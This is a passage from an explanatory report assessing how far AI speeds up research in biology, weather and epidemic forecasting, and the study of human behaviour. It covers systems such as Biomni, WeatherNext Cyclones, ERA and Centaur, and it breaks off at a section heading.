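After glutamate failed to make formic acid more harmful, the software looked for other chemicals inside the cells that were associated with better growth. It chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one the laboratory had in stock. In the next experiment, aminoadipate partly protected the yeast, which nobody had shown before. The effect was modest, about 7% per millimole per litre, and hard to interpret because both chemicals are highly toxic to yeast on their own.

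The last hypothesis in the table needed no new experiment. The laboratory had already grown yeast with proline and formic acid, because proline was the control in the aminoadipate test. The system found those results in its database and gave the hypothesis a lower priority. As the database grows, existing results could make new experiments unnecessary more often.

People still prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, moved some of the plates, carried files between machines that were not networked, and checked that each experiment was safe. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that people's only intellectual contribution was setting the system's scope and limits. This was a large contribution, because it determined which facts, substances and kinds of experiment the system could consider. The language models had trouble with hypotheses that combined several conditions, and sometimes got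 the direction of an effect wrong.

King expects such laboratories to investigate biology much faster than is possible today, but says people remain essential for setting priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing ethics (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). The yeast study tested whether the whole cycle works and did not measure how much time it saves. It evaluated less than 0.5% of its hypotheses, so generating them faster would not have helped. Faster progress would require more robots or a better way of choosing which hypotheses to test.

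### Biomni and the human experts

Biomni, an AI research system from Stanford University, speeds up work that biologists do on computers. Its developers published it in *Science* in July 2026, and Stanford's *Meet Biomni* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 laboratories use a prototype. A scientist asks a question in ordinary language, and a language model plans the analysis, picks tools and databases, writes code, and changes the plan if something fails.

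The earlier preprint, *Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compared the system with human experts. On questions that require searching biological databases, Biomni answered 74.4% correctly and the experts 74.7%. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it scored 81.9% and the experts 78.8%. A similar language model that could write code but lacked Biomni's specialised tools answered only 40.8% of the database questions correctly. Much of Biomni's ability therefore comes from access to databases that biologists spent decades filling.

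Another test used ten tasks in cloning, the routine work of inserting a piece of DNA into a carrier such as a plasmid. Biomni, a postdoctoral researcher with more than five years' experience and a less experienced trainee each wrote full instructions, which experts judged without knowing who had written them. Biomni matched the postdoctoral researcher and beat the trainee. *A Research Agent for All Biology* gives Biomni's average score as about 4.5 out of 5. The test shows that Biomni can do this work well, but it included only one person at each level, so it doesn't show how Biomni compares with experts in general.

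A scientist also followed Biomni's instructions for a real cloning task. Bacterial colonies appeared the next day, and the two the scientist checked had exactly the right DNA. Biomni wrote the instructions much faster than a person would have, but the bacteria still needed a night to grow.

The most quoted speed-up comes from Biomni's analysis of more than 450 files from wearable sensors. Biomni finished in 40 minutes, and Jure Leskovec, the senior author, estimates that a person would have needed at least 60 hours. That would make Biomni 90 times as fast, but nobody timed a person doing the task, and the result needs careful checking. Biomni reported that people's temperature rose by an average of 2.19°C after meals, and by as much as 15.56°C. The higher figure is far too large to be a response to food, and more likely comes from a loose sensor or a warm room. The mealtimes also need checking,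 because Biomni inferred them from people's blood sugar. If a scientist spent eight hours checking the analysis, the speed-up would fall to about seven times.

Huang and colleagues say in their preprint that Biomni still struggles with clinical judgement, new kinds of experimental reasoning and deep biological thinking. Their tests used language models from early 2025, so newer models may do better at the reasoning. The medical reference service epocrates reports that physical experiments remain largely out of Biomni's reach and that a scientist must verify its answers. Faster analysis will help most where laboratories have data that nobody has had time to examine, which Huang and colleagues say is common.

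### How fast a whole project could become

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated how much AI could speed up an entire biomedical project. They divided research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication, and classed carrying out the experiments as physical work and the other eight tasks as cognitive. They collected 20 published speed-ups from 16 sources. Based on the lower figures, they assumed that current AI could make both kinds of work twice as fast, and based on the higher ones, that future AI could make cognitive work 100 times as fast and physical work 25 times as fast.

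Their formula is Amdahl's law with a fixed amount of biological waiting:

total time = (time AI can shorten ÷ speed-up) + time it cannot shorten

Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, including three months of waiting for cells or animals. The table gives the project's length in months.

| | Physical work unchanged | Physical work 2 times as fast | Physical work 25 times as fast |
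|---|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive work unchanged** | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| **Cognitive work 2 times as fast** | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| **Cognitive work 100 times as fast** | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Current AI makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and the future AI makes it ten times as fast. With the future AI, the project takes 3.6 months, three of which are spent waiting for biological processes.

The evidence behind the speed-ups is weak. Three of the eight cognitive figures come from consulting, professional writing and programming, not from biomedicine. To estimate the speed-up for analysing RNA data, Hebenstreit and colleagues compared the five minutes an AI system took with the 10 to 12 hours quoted by two university service facilities. Two of the physical figures come from the website of a company that rents out automated laboratories, and another comes from a student's anecdote about repeating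 years of work in a week. Three more come from one protein-engineering study. One of these is the speed-up the project achieved, which was at most twofold, because it took six months instead of the usual six to 12. The other two, of up to 50 times, describe what the same laboratory might achieve with better planning or continuous operation.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. Seven of the eight thought a 25-fold speed-up was too high for carrying out experiments, and all seven who answered thought 100-fold was too high for designing them. The researchers had been shown the published speed-ups first, which might have made the high estimates seem more believable. One researcher pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a fixed amount of time. Another had spent a year of a project optimising the wrong thing, and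 worried that a robotic laboratory running day and night would waste money faster.

All eight considered the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools at least a moderate limit. Hebenstreit and colleagues also list the cost of automated laboratories, access to good data, and the pace of institutions. For example, ethics approval takes an average of 50 to 138 days. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a paper in each round. Software that did the reviewers' work instantly would barely shorten the process unless journals also eliminated the waiting.

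This greatly affects the estimate because Hebenstreit and colleagues count ethics approval and publication as cognitive work that AI could make 100 times as fast. The eight researchers' projects lasted 72 months on average, including 16 months for these two tasks and 20 months for experiments. If a quarter of the experimental time is biological waiting, as in the three-year example, the future AI would shorten the average project to about six months, a 12-fold speedup. If approval and publication still took 16 months, the project would take 22 months, a speedup of only 3.3 times. Researchers can avoid part of this delay by sharing results as preprints before peer review.

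The estimates leave out the possibility of AI replacing experiments with simulations, or choosing experiments so well that a project needs fewer of them. In the three-year example, a cell model that halved the biological waiting would cut the project from 3.6 months to about 2.1, making it 17 times as fast instead of ten. But a team can safely skip an experiment only if the model has already accurately predicted results for similar cells, and checking those predictions also takes experiments.

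## Weather and epidemics: models scored against past records

Weather forecasters can test a new model against decades of records of past weather, which is much faster than growing cells to test a prediction about them, as biologists must. Epidemiologists can do the same with records of past outbreaks, although these are shorter and messier. Both fields therefore have an automatic check like those that help AI write software, and weather forecasting also has the plentiful data that cell biology lacks.

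### How a learned weather model works

A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of physics to calculate how the air at each point will change, which takes a lot of computing. A learned weather model instead uses a neural network trained on many past examples to predict the weather a few hours ahead. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, July 2023) presented Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei trained on 39 years of global data. Its single forecasts were more accurate than those of the best physics-based system on every variable tested.

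WeatherNext Cyclones, Google DeepMind's hurricane model, works in a similar way. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, describe the steps:

1. The model takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago. Each state consists of 84 quantities, such as temperature and wind at different heights, for about a million points around the globe.
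2. It predicts the state six hours from now, along with the position, wind speed and size of any tropical cyclone (the general name for hurricanes and typhoons).
3. It treats this prediction as the new present and predicts the next six hours.
4. After 60 rounds, it has a 15-day forecast.

An error in one step carries over into all later steps, so the team trained the model first on single steps, then on several in a row, with its own predictions as input.

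Nobody has measured the whole atmosphere every six hours, so the training data come mostly from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which reconstructs past weather by running a physics-based model and correcting it with observations. The team used 40 years of these reconstructions, plus more recent data from ECMWF's daily forecasting. The grid points are about 28 km apart, which is too coarse to show a hurricane's strongest winds, so the team added a second dataset in which experts had recorded the track, strength and size of nearly 5,000 storms. Although this dataset is only about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the reconstructions, adding it made long-range track forecasts as accurate as forecasts made about six hours later without it.

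### How forecasters score a prediction

A single forecast is easy to score. If a model puts a hurricane 100 km from where it ends up, the error is 100 km. But small uncertainties in today's weather can grow into large ones within days, so forecasters usually run a model many times with slight variations. The result is an ensemble, a set of possible futures that shows how likely each outcome is. A common way to score one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

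CRPS = (average distance between the forecasts and the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between two forecasts picked at random)

Suppose that a storm will have winds of either 90 or 110 knots, with equal probability.

| Forecast | Score if the wind is 90 | Score if the wind is 110 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 every time | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 every time | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Half the ensemble 90, half 110 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

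The honest forecast gets the best score. A model trained to minimise average squared error would instead predict 100, a wind speed that never occurs. For the same reason, many earlier AI models produced blurred maps with weak storms. Alet and colleagues trained WeatherNext Cyclones on a version of the CRPS to avoid this.

### A decade of progress in one model

Alet and colleagues tested the model on storms from 2023 to 2025, training it each time only on data from before the test year. For 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts missed the storm's centre by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the leading system for tracks. The ensemble's error reached 230 km at about 3.75 days, so the AI model gave about 30 hours' more warning at the same accuracy. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a high-resolution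 US model built for hurricanes.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) compares these gains with the trend of the past 20 years and concludes that they equal about a decade of ordinary progress. Pangu-Weather appeared in July 2023, and DeepMind began publishing live hurricane forecasts in June 2025. If AI produced a decade of progress in those two years, forecasting improved about five times as fast as usual. But researchers were working on learned weather models before 2023, and if the gains took five years, forecasting improved only twice as fast as usual.

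Most of the gain also came in one jump. GenCast, an earlier AI model from DeepMind, had an average five-day error of 335 km, only slightly smaller than the physics-based ensemble's. It is too early to know whether later models will keep improving at this pace.

The paper has 32 authors from Google, the US National Hurricane Center, Colorado State University and the UK Met Office, and they chose the data, the network's design and the scoring rule. The model is a prediction tool that people built, so its success is good evidence of what people can do with such tools, but not of how fast an AI research system could build one.

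The model also needs much less computing power to make a forecast. One 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's chips, so DeepMind can run 1,000 for each storm instead of the usual 50. The smallest risk that 50 forecasts can show is one in 50, or 2%, while 1,000 can show a risk of 0.1%. Such small risks matter to people who can protect something valuable at little cost. Alet and colleagues found that for precautions costing a thousandth of the possible loss, 1,000 forecasts made seven days ahead were more useful than 50 made five days ahead.

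### The 2026 hurricane season

Live forecasts are a better test than past storms because nobody can adjust a model to fit weather that hasn't happened yet. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. It was about as accurate as the official forecasts on wind speed, but a blend of several models, corrected for their known biases, did best.

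James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre and a co-author of the *Nature* paper, supplied the figures. His co-authorship is a small concern because the forecasts are public and others can repeat the comparison. A bigger weakness is that the Atlantic had no hurricanes until October, so the figures cover only Pacific storms and weaker Atlantic ones. According to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), when the first Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, formed, conventional models initially predicted that it would move towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle.

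The season was not a clean comparison between people and a machine, because the centre's forecasters have used DeepMind's model since 2025. They also deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, since a city can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again. Lowry notes that the model's early tracks for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii, were more accurate on average than the official ones but jumped around far more.

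The older models are still useful. Alet and colleagues calculated that adding DeepMind's model to the average of the centre's other models would cut track errors by 28% and wind-speed errors by 6%. At long range, the average of the older models predicted wind speed better than DeepMind's model alone.

New hurricane models usually take years to refine after their introduction, according to Meszaros, but the centre adopted this one in its first season. Forecasters could run it alongside their existing models and compare the results every day without putting anyone at risk, which doctors can't do with a new drug.

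### Forecasting programs that AI wrote

Google has also built a system that writes the models itself, called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, gave it tasks in which a computer can score every attempt. ERA works through the same loop of rewriting and scoring as OpenEvolve, but keeps every program in a tree, in which each new version branches off from the one it was based on. To choose which program to rewrite next, it calculates a priority for each:

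priority = rank + (1/n) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this program)

Here n is the number of programs so far, and rank runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A program's visits are one plus the number of later versions descended from it, and the total is the sum of all programs' visits.

Suppose ERA has written ten programs with 25 visits in total. The best has a rank of 1, but three attempts to improve it have failed, so it has four visits and a priority of 1 + 0.5/5 = 1.10. The second-best has a rank of 0.89 and only one visit, so its priority is 0.89 + 0.5/2 = 1.14. ERA therefore rewrites the second-best. If that doesn't lead to a better program, the search can go back to any earlier one. Scores usually stop improving after 300 to 1,000 attempts.

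The search helps most models, but some much more than others. On a flu forecasting task, it reduced the error by 21% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by less than 1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with taking the best of many separate attempts by the same model.

Users can also add a summary of a published method to ERA's prompt, or ask ERA to combine two methods. This was particularly useful for forecasting COVID-19. Each week, dozens of expert teams send the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) predictions of hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. The CDC combines these predictions into an ensemble that is hard to beat. ERA reimplemented eight of the teams' methods from short descriptions, and six of its versions scored better than the originals. Of 26 hybrids of two methods, 11 scored better than both of the methods they combined.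 One successful hybrid combined a model of how diseases spread with a statistical model that follows recent trends.

Fourteen of ERA's programs beat the CDC ensemble, but this comparison covered only three weeks of forecasts. For the whole 2024–25 season, Aygün and colleagues had ERA choose a new model for each forecasting period by comparing candidates on the previous six weeks. On an error score similar to the CRPS, where lower is better, these models averaged 26 and the CDC ensemble averaged 29.

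ERA did well on other tasks too. One was to combine measurements of single cells from different laboratories without mistaking differences between laboratories for differences between cells. On a public benchmark, 40 of the 87 methods ERA tried beat every published method. The best scored 14% higher than the previous leader, mainly because ERA had joined two existing methods on its 429th attempt. ERA also produced expert-level programs for labelling satellite images and for predicting the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish brain.

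Aygün and colleagues report that ERA cuts the time to explore a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days. They also distinguish this work from scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about causes and theories. For example, a program can forecast hospital admissions well without explaining why an outbreak began.

### When later data leak into the test

Scoring a model against past records is fast, but it can overstate the model's accuracy if the records were later revised. Hospitals often report late, so a state might report 60 admissions for last week, then raise the figure to 100 once the missing reports arrive. A model tested a year later starts from 100, so it does better than a team that had to forecast from 60 at the time.

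In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) sorted the forecasts by how much the CDC later revised the most recent figure at the time of each forecast. They found that information leaked through these revisions explains nearly all of ERA's lead over the CDC ensemble in 2024–25.

| Later revision of the most recent figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's error compared with the CDC ensemble's |
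|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 20% | Same |
| 1–5% | 21% | 8% lower |
| 5–10% | 20% | 5% lower |
| 10–25% | 22% | 10% lower |
| More than 25% | 18% | 31% lower |

Nine of the 1,430 cases accounted for a fifth of the total difference. The table is still consistent with a small real gain, since a revision of 1–5% seems too small to explain an 8% lead, though revisions to earlier weeks may also have contributed. Matching the CDC ensemble would still be a good result for AI-written programs. But the original paper argued that its gains were not statistical artefacts, and *Nature* published it before Bracher and Funk re-examined the data.

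As with loopholes in software tests, a search through a thousand programs tends to pick those that benefit most from the flaw.

The best solution is to forecast the future. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, used a revised version of ERA during the 2025–26 season to predict hospital admissions for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common lung infection. The system wrote varied models for each disease, and the team combined them into an ensemble that consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensembles. According to Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, the ensemble had the best average accuracy of any entrant for all three diseases.

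This is strong evidence because the CDC received the forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. CDC (2026) lists Google's flu model among its live forecasts. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that the CDC's flu ensemble had been among the best forecasts every year and that teams tended to improve the longer they took part, so a newcomer had little reason to expect to win. Some caution is warranted because a consultant to the project runs the public flu and COVID-19 leaderboards, and in April the RSV result came only from Google's own analysis (Google Research, 2026). But Bracher and Funk, who had exposed the earlier error, also report that the system came top for all three diseases and call its live performance convincing, though they add that rankings can change a lot from one season to the next.

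ERA can write a model in hours or days, but the live test ran from November to May, and a faster system would not have shortened the season. Researchers can avoid some of the wait by saving a copy of the data each week, so that later tests use exactly the data forecasters had at the time.

### Dependence on observations

DeepMind's hurricane model can produce a forecast in under a minute, but the forecast arrives about 6.5 hours after the observations it is based on. Most of that delay comes from collecting the observations and waiting for ECMWF to turn them into a complete picture of the atmosphere, so a faster neural network would barely shorten it. Alet and colleagues say future progress will also require models that work directly from raw observations.

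In *TC-Next*, Wang and Chen (2026) describe a model that uses infrared satellite images and another AI model's weather forecast to predict a storm's track and wind speed up to 24 hours ahead. Adding the images reduced track errors at every forecast range. When applied to DeepMind's weather forecasts for the 2025 western Pacific season, the model predicted wind speed more accurately than DeepMind's own method for extracting storms from its forecasts. The images therefore seem to contain useful information that the reconstructed weather leaves out, although the comparison with DeepMind covers one season in one ocean.

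Errors in the reconstructions also carry over to the AI models trained on them. ECMWF's own AI model predicts hurricane tracks well, but Lowry reports that its forecasts of hurricane strength in 2025 were worse than a guess based on past averages. The model had been trained on data too coarse to show the strongest winds. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a simple correction, which reduced the error by a factor of three when applied to the 2025 storms. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* shows that the corrected forecasts for Hurricane Fausto in July 2026 followed the storm's strengthening, while the uncorrected ones stayed too weak.

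### Rare extremes

Learned models have few examples of the most dangerous storms to train on. One test is whether they can predict rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots within a day. Alet and colleagues scored this by dividing the number of correct warnings by the sum of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. Google DeepMind's model raised the best score from just under 0.3 to 0.5. At 0.5, there is still one false alarm or missed event for every correct warning. The company reports that the model helped the National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly before it hit Jamaica in 2025.

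*Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* tested the AI models Pangu-Weather and GraphCast on a series of storms that hit the UK in February 2020. Both tended to underestimate the storms' strength, especially more than five to seven days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble also tended to underestimate it, and the AI models predicted surface winds at least as well as the ensemble did.

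Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a second, less visible problem. In the study it covers, two AI models produced hurricane winds that looked realistic but broke physical rules. Both models tended to make the storm's inner core too large, particularly in stronger storms. A model can score well on a storm's track and top wind speed and still give a misleading picture of the damage, because flooding and wind damage also depend on how the winds are arranged. Better measures of storm structure would help catch such errors.

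None of these tests shows how well a model would predict a storm stronger than any in its training data. Researchers can partly test this by leaving the strongest recorded storms out of the training data and checking whether the model can still predict them.

### Climate projections

Scoring works much less well for climate models than for weather models. Researchers can score a five-day forecast within a week, but they must wait until 2060 to score a projection for that year. Past records also help less, because the 40 years of reconstructions that DeepMind used contain about 58,000 six-hour steps but only two separate 20-year periods. A search like ERA's could easily find a program that matches both periods by chance. Future climates will also be warmer than any in the training data, so matching the past would not prove that a model has learned the right physics.

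Even waiting does not fully solve the problem, because a climate projection usually predicts what will happen if emissions follow a certain path. If countries emit more or less than that, scientists comparing the projection with the temperature in 2060 will have to work out how much of the difference comes from the emissions and how much from the model.

AI can still speed up climate research where researchers can score the results now. Google Research used ERA to build a model that estimates carbon dioxide in the air from the images of a weather satellite not designed to measure it. The existing carbon dioxide satellite measures narrow strips and returns to each place every 16 days, while the new model gives an estimate every ten minutes across the area the weather satellite covers. The team checked the model against satellite measurements from other years and instruments on the ground,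 and found that it captured real changes in carbon dioxide. These estimates could help scientists measure how much carbon forests and oceans absorb, which climate models have to get right.

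## Human behaviour: models of people and societies

A climate projection depends on future emissions, which depend on what billions of people decide to buy, build and vote for. No known equations describe those decisions as well as physics describes moving air. Unlike hurricanes, people also react to forecasts. Researchers use AI to predict the results of behavioural experiments, simulate survey respondents and forecast events such as elections. All three can be much faster than recruiting people, but their usefulness depends on validity, meaning whether a result about simulated people also holds for real ones.

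### Predicting the results of experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and compare the groups' answers. For example, one group might read an appeal to get vaccinated and another a neutral text. If 62% of the first group and 60% of the second then say they would get the vaccine, the appeal's effect is two percentage points.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *AI Forecasting*, collected 70 US experiments that measured how reading a text changed people's answers, with 476 effects and about 105,000 participants. They predicted the effects by having OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would answer after reading each text. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies that GPT-4 could not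 have seen in training, so it did not come only from memorised results.

*Nature* published the final version of the study in 2026. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 was good at ranking treatments but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Its predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone. The correlations were lower for a second set of 15 megastudies, which are large field experiments that test many treatments at once on one sample (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022, *A guide to megastudies*). Expert forecasters predicted the results of these megastudies about as well as GPT-4 did.

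Another large test, *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), replaced the human participants in 154 published experiments with GPT-4. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. An interaction might be that an appeal persuades young people but not old ones, which a health agency would need to know before choosing its audience.

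### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to build one model that predicts people's choices in any psychology experiment that researchers can describe in words. They made the model, Centaur, by further training Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open language model, on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The training took about five days on a single chip.

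In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines without knowing which pays more. Given the instructions and the participant's choices and winnings so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice. Binz and colleagues scored it by the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44 on people left out of its training data, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means Centaur typically gave the real choice a 64% chance (e^−0.44), while the specialised models gave it 57%.

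Centaur also beat the specialised models when Binz and colleagues changed an experiment's story from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third slot machine to a two-machine game from its training data. For logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data, it typically gave the participant's actual answer a probability of only 19%, up from 15% for Llama without the extra training.

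Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs to understand the experiments to predict people's choices. On the four tasks it predicted best, they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". If Centaur relied on understanding the instructions, it should then have done badly, but it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when given only the earlier choices. This is probably because choices follow patterns. Somebody who has picked the left machine nine times in a row will probably pick it again, whatever the game. Centaur did predict better with the original text, so it was using some of the information in it.

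Other tests, by Bowers and colleagues, found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very unlike a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that hidden regularities in the training data may explain part of Centaur's success. Centaur can still be useful for predicting the results of experiments like those it learned from. But success on those experiments is a poor basis for concluding that it works like a human mind, or that it would predict how people behave under rules that nobody has tried.

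### Simulating individual people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 real American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire, took a personality test and took part in several experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. In a 2026 revision, the team gave Claude Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each person and asked it to predict that person's answers.

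| Basis for the prediction | Share of survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race and other basic facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting people's answers from basic facts about them was hardly better than assuming everybody gives the most common answer. The interviews helped a lot, and most of the benefit remained when Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript.

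An earlier version of the study reported an accuracy of 85%. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) explains that this is the simulation's accuracy divided by the participants' consistency with themselves. On the newer figures, that ratio is 72.8/79.5, or 92%, but always choosing the most common answer would score 75% (59.3/79.5). A more informative result is that the simulation closes about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer's accuracy and people's own consistency, or (72.8 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3).

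The simulations did worse when money was at stake, in games where participants could keep it, share it or trust somebody else with it. However much information Claude had, its predictions were no better than assuming that everybody made the average choice, partly because the simulated players were too rational. This is a serious weakness for studying policies such as taxes and subsidies, which work by changing what people gain from a choice.

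Five of the 11 authors founded or own shares in companies that simulate people, though they collected the data before those companies existed. The *Funhouse Mirrors* study had less favourable results. Its simulated individuals, or "digital twins", were only modestly more accurate than a generic language model, and their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of the real people.

### Too little variety

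Simulated people also tend to be too much alike. When Claude had only basic facts about the participants in Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of its answers to a typical question was 70% of the real figure. With interviews and survey answers, this rose to 87%. The simulated people's opinions also matched their ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.57 with basic facts and 0.38 with the fuller information, compared with 0.26 in reality. Many real conservatives hold some liberal opinions and vice versa, but a simulation based on a short profile tends to produce a stereotype.

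Too little variety in simulated people's answers can make a treatment look more effective than it is. Researchers often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups by the spread of answers within them. If the spread is 70% of its true size, the effect looks 1.4 times as large as it should, even if the difference is right. In five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated with simulated people, the typical effect was 8.2 times too large with basic facts and 4.9 times too large with the fuller information, so lack of variety was probably only part of the problem.

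These errors matter when researchers decide how many people to recruit. If an appeal's true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, a study needs about 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If a simulation predicts twice the true effect, researchers using the same inverse-square rule as in drug trials will recruit only 100 per group, and their chance of detecting the effect will fall to about 30%.

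### Answers already in the training data

A language model can appear to simulate the public when it is really repeating published polls. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) found that a simulated poll came within 2.1 percentage points of a real one on Donald Trump's approval rating, which pollsters measure constantly, but that errors reached 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The report comes from Verasight, a survey company that could lose business to simulated polls, but Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, reached a similar conclusion. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated surveys estimated the public mood poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that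 simulated surveys exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

The biases differ between tasks. Bickley notes that in the study of 70 experiments, GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white people and Republicans. Predicting how much a message changes Republicans' answers is a different task from predicting the answers themselves, so a simulation may do well at only one of them. Researchers therefore need new data from real people whenever they use a simulation for a new purpose, especially a new topic, where a simulation would otherwise save the most work.

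### Forecasting contests

In forecasting contests, people and AI systems estimate the probability of events such as a company going public by a certain date. According to AFP, AI systems took the top two places in one such contest, the Metaculus Cup, in September 2026. No AI system had won it before. In August, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) showed AI systems in first, fourth and fifth place. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

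Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 in the spring and 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap is far too small to show that either team was better. Four individual professionals still beat every AI system.

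The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion on its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. But some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and entrants can see the current market price. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, found in *The Copier Line* (2026) that 442 of the 527 entrants scored worse than that price and that none reliably beat it. An entrant could therefore do better than most by copying the market price, which reflects what human bettors already believe.

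AI forecasts are faster to get than human ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while anybody can put a question to an AI system straight away. As with the flu forecasts, though, people still have to wait for the outcome to find out whether a forecast was right.

### Why a good forecast may be a bad guide to policy

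A forecaster can predict events accurately without knowing what causes them. Alexander gives the example of whether the US economy is more likely to be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes even if the result has no effect on the economy, because a weak economy can turn voters against a Republican president and stay weak after the election.

To see how misleading this can be, suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before the election. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is weak and 20% if it is strong. Whoever wins, the economy is bad the next year 70% of the time if it was weak before, and 20% if it was strong. The chance of a bad economy after a Democratic win is then

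0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

and after a Republican win it is

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%.

Both forecasts are correct, but voting Republican to avoid a bad economy would be a mistake. A forecaster could remove the error by comparing only cases where the economy was the same beforehand. But there may be many such factors, some of them unknown. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which are too many for people to forecast one by one, but an AI system could do it.

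AI systems' answers to "if" questions, such as what would have happened if a different candidate had won an election, are hard to check because nobody can rerun the election. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. About a year before Alexander's article, the institute found that AI systems did much worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones.

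### Few elections, recessions and pandemics

Large events happen too rarely to provide much data. The US held only 20 presidential elections from 1948 to 2024. A rule that picks winners at random has a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 of them right. If an AI research system tried 1,000 useless rules, about six would do that well by chance. The millions of voters in each election are not independent cases, because they all face the same candidates and national economy.

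Elections in other countries add data, but their parties and voting systems differ. Forecasting contests avoid the shortage of data by asking hundreds of smaller questions, so they can show that a system is good at predicting ordinary political and economic news. They give little evidence of how well it would predict the effects of a pandemic or a financial crisis.

### The Lucas critique

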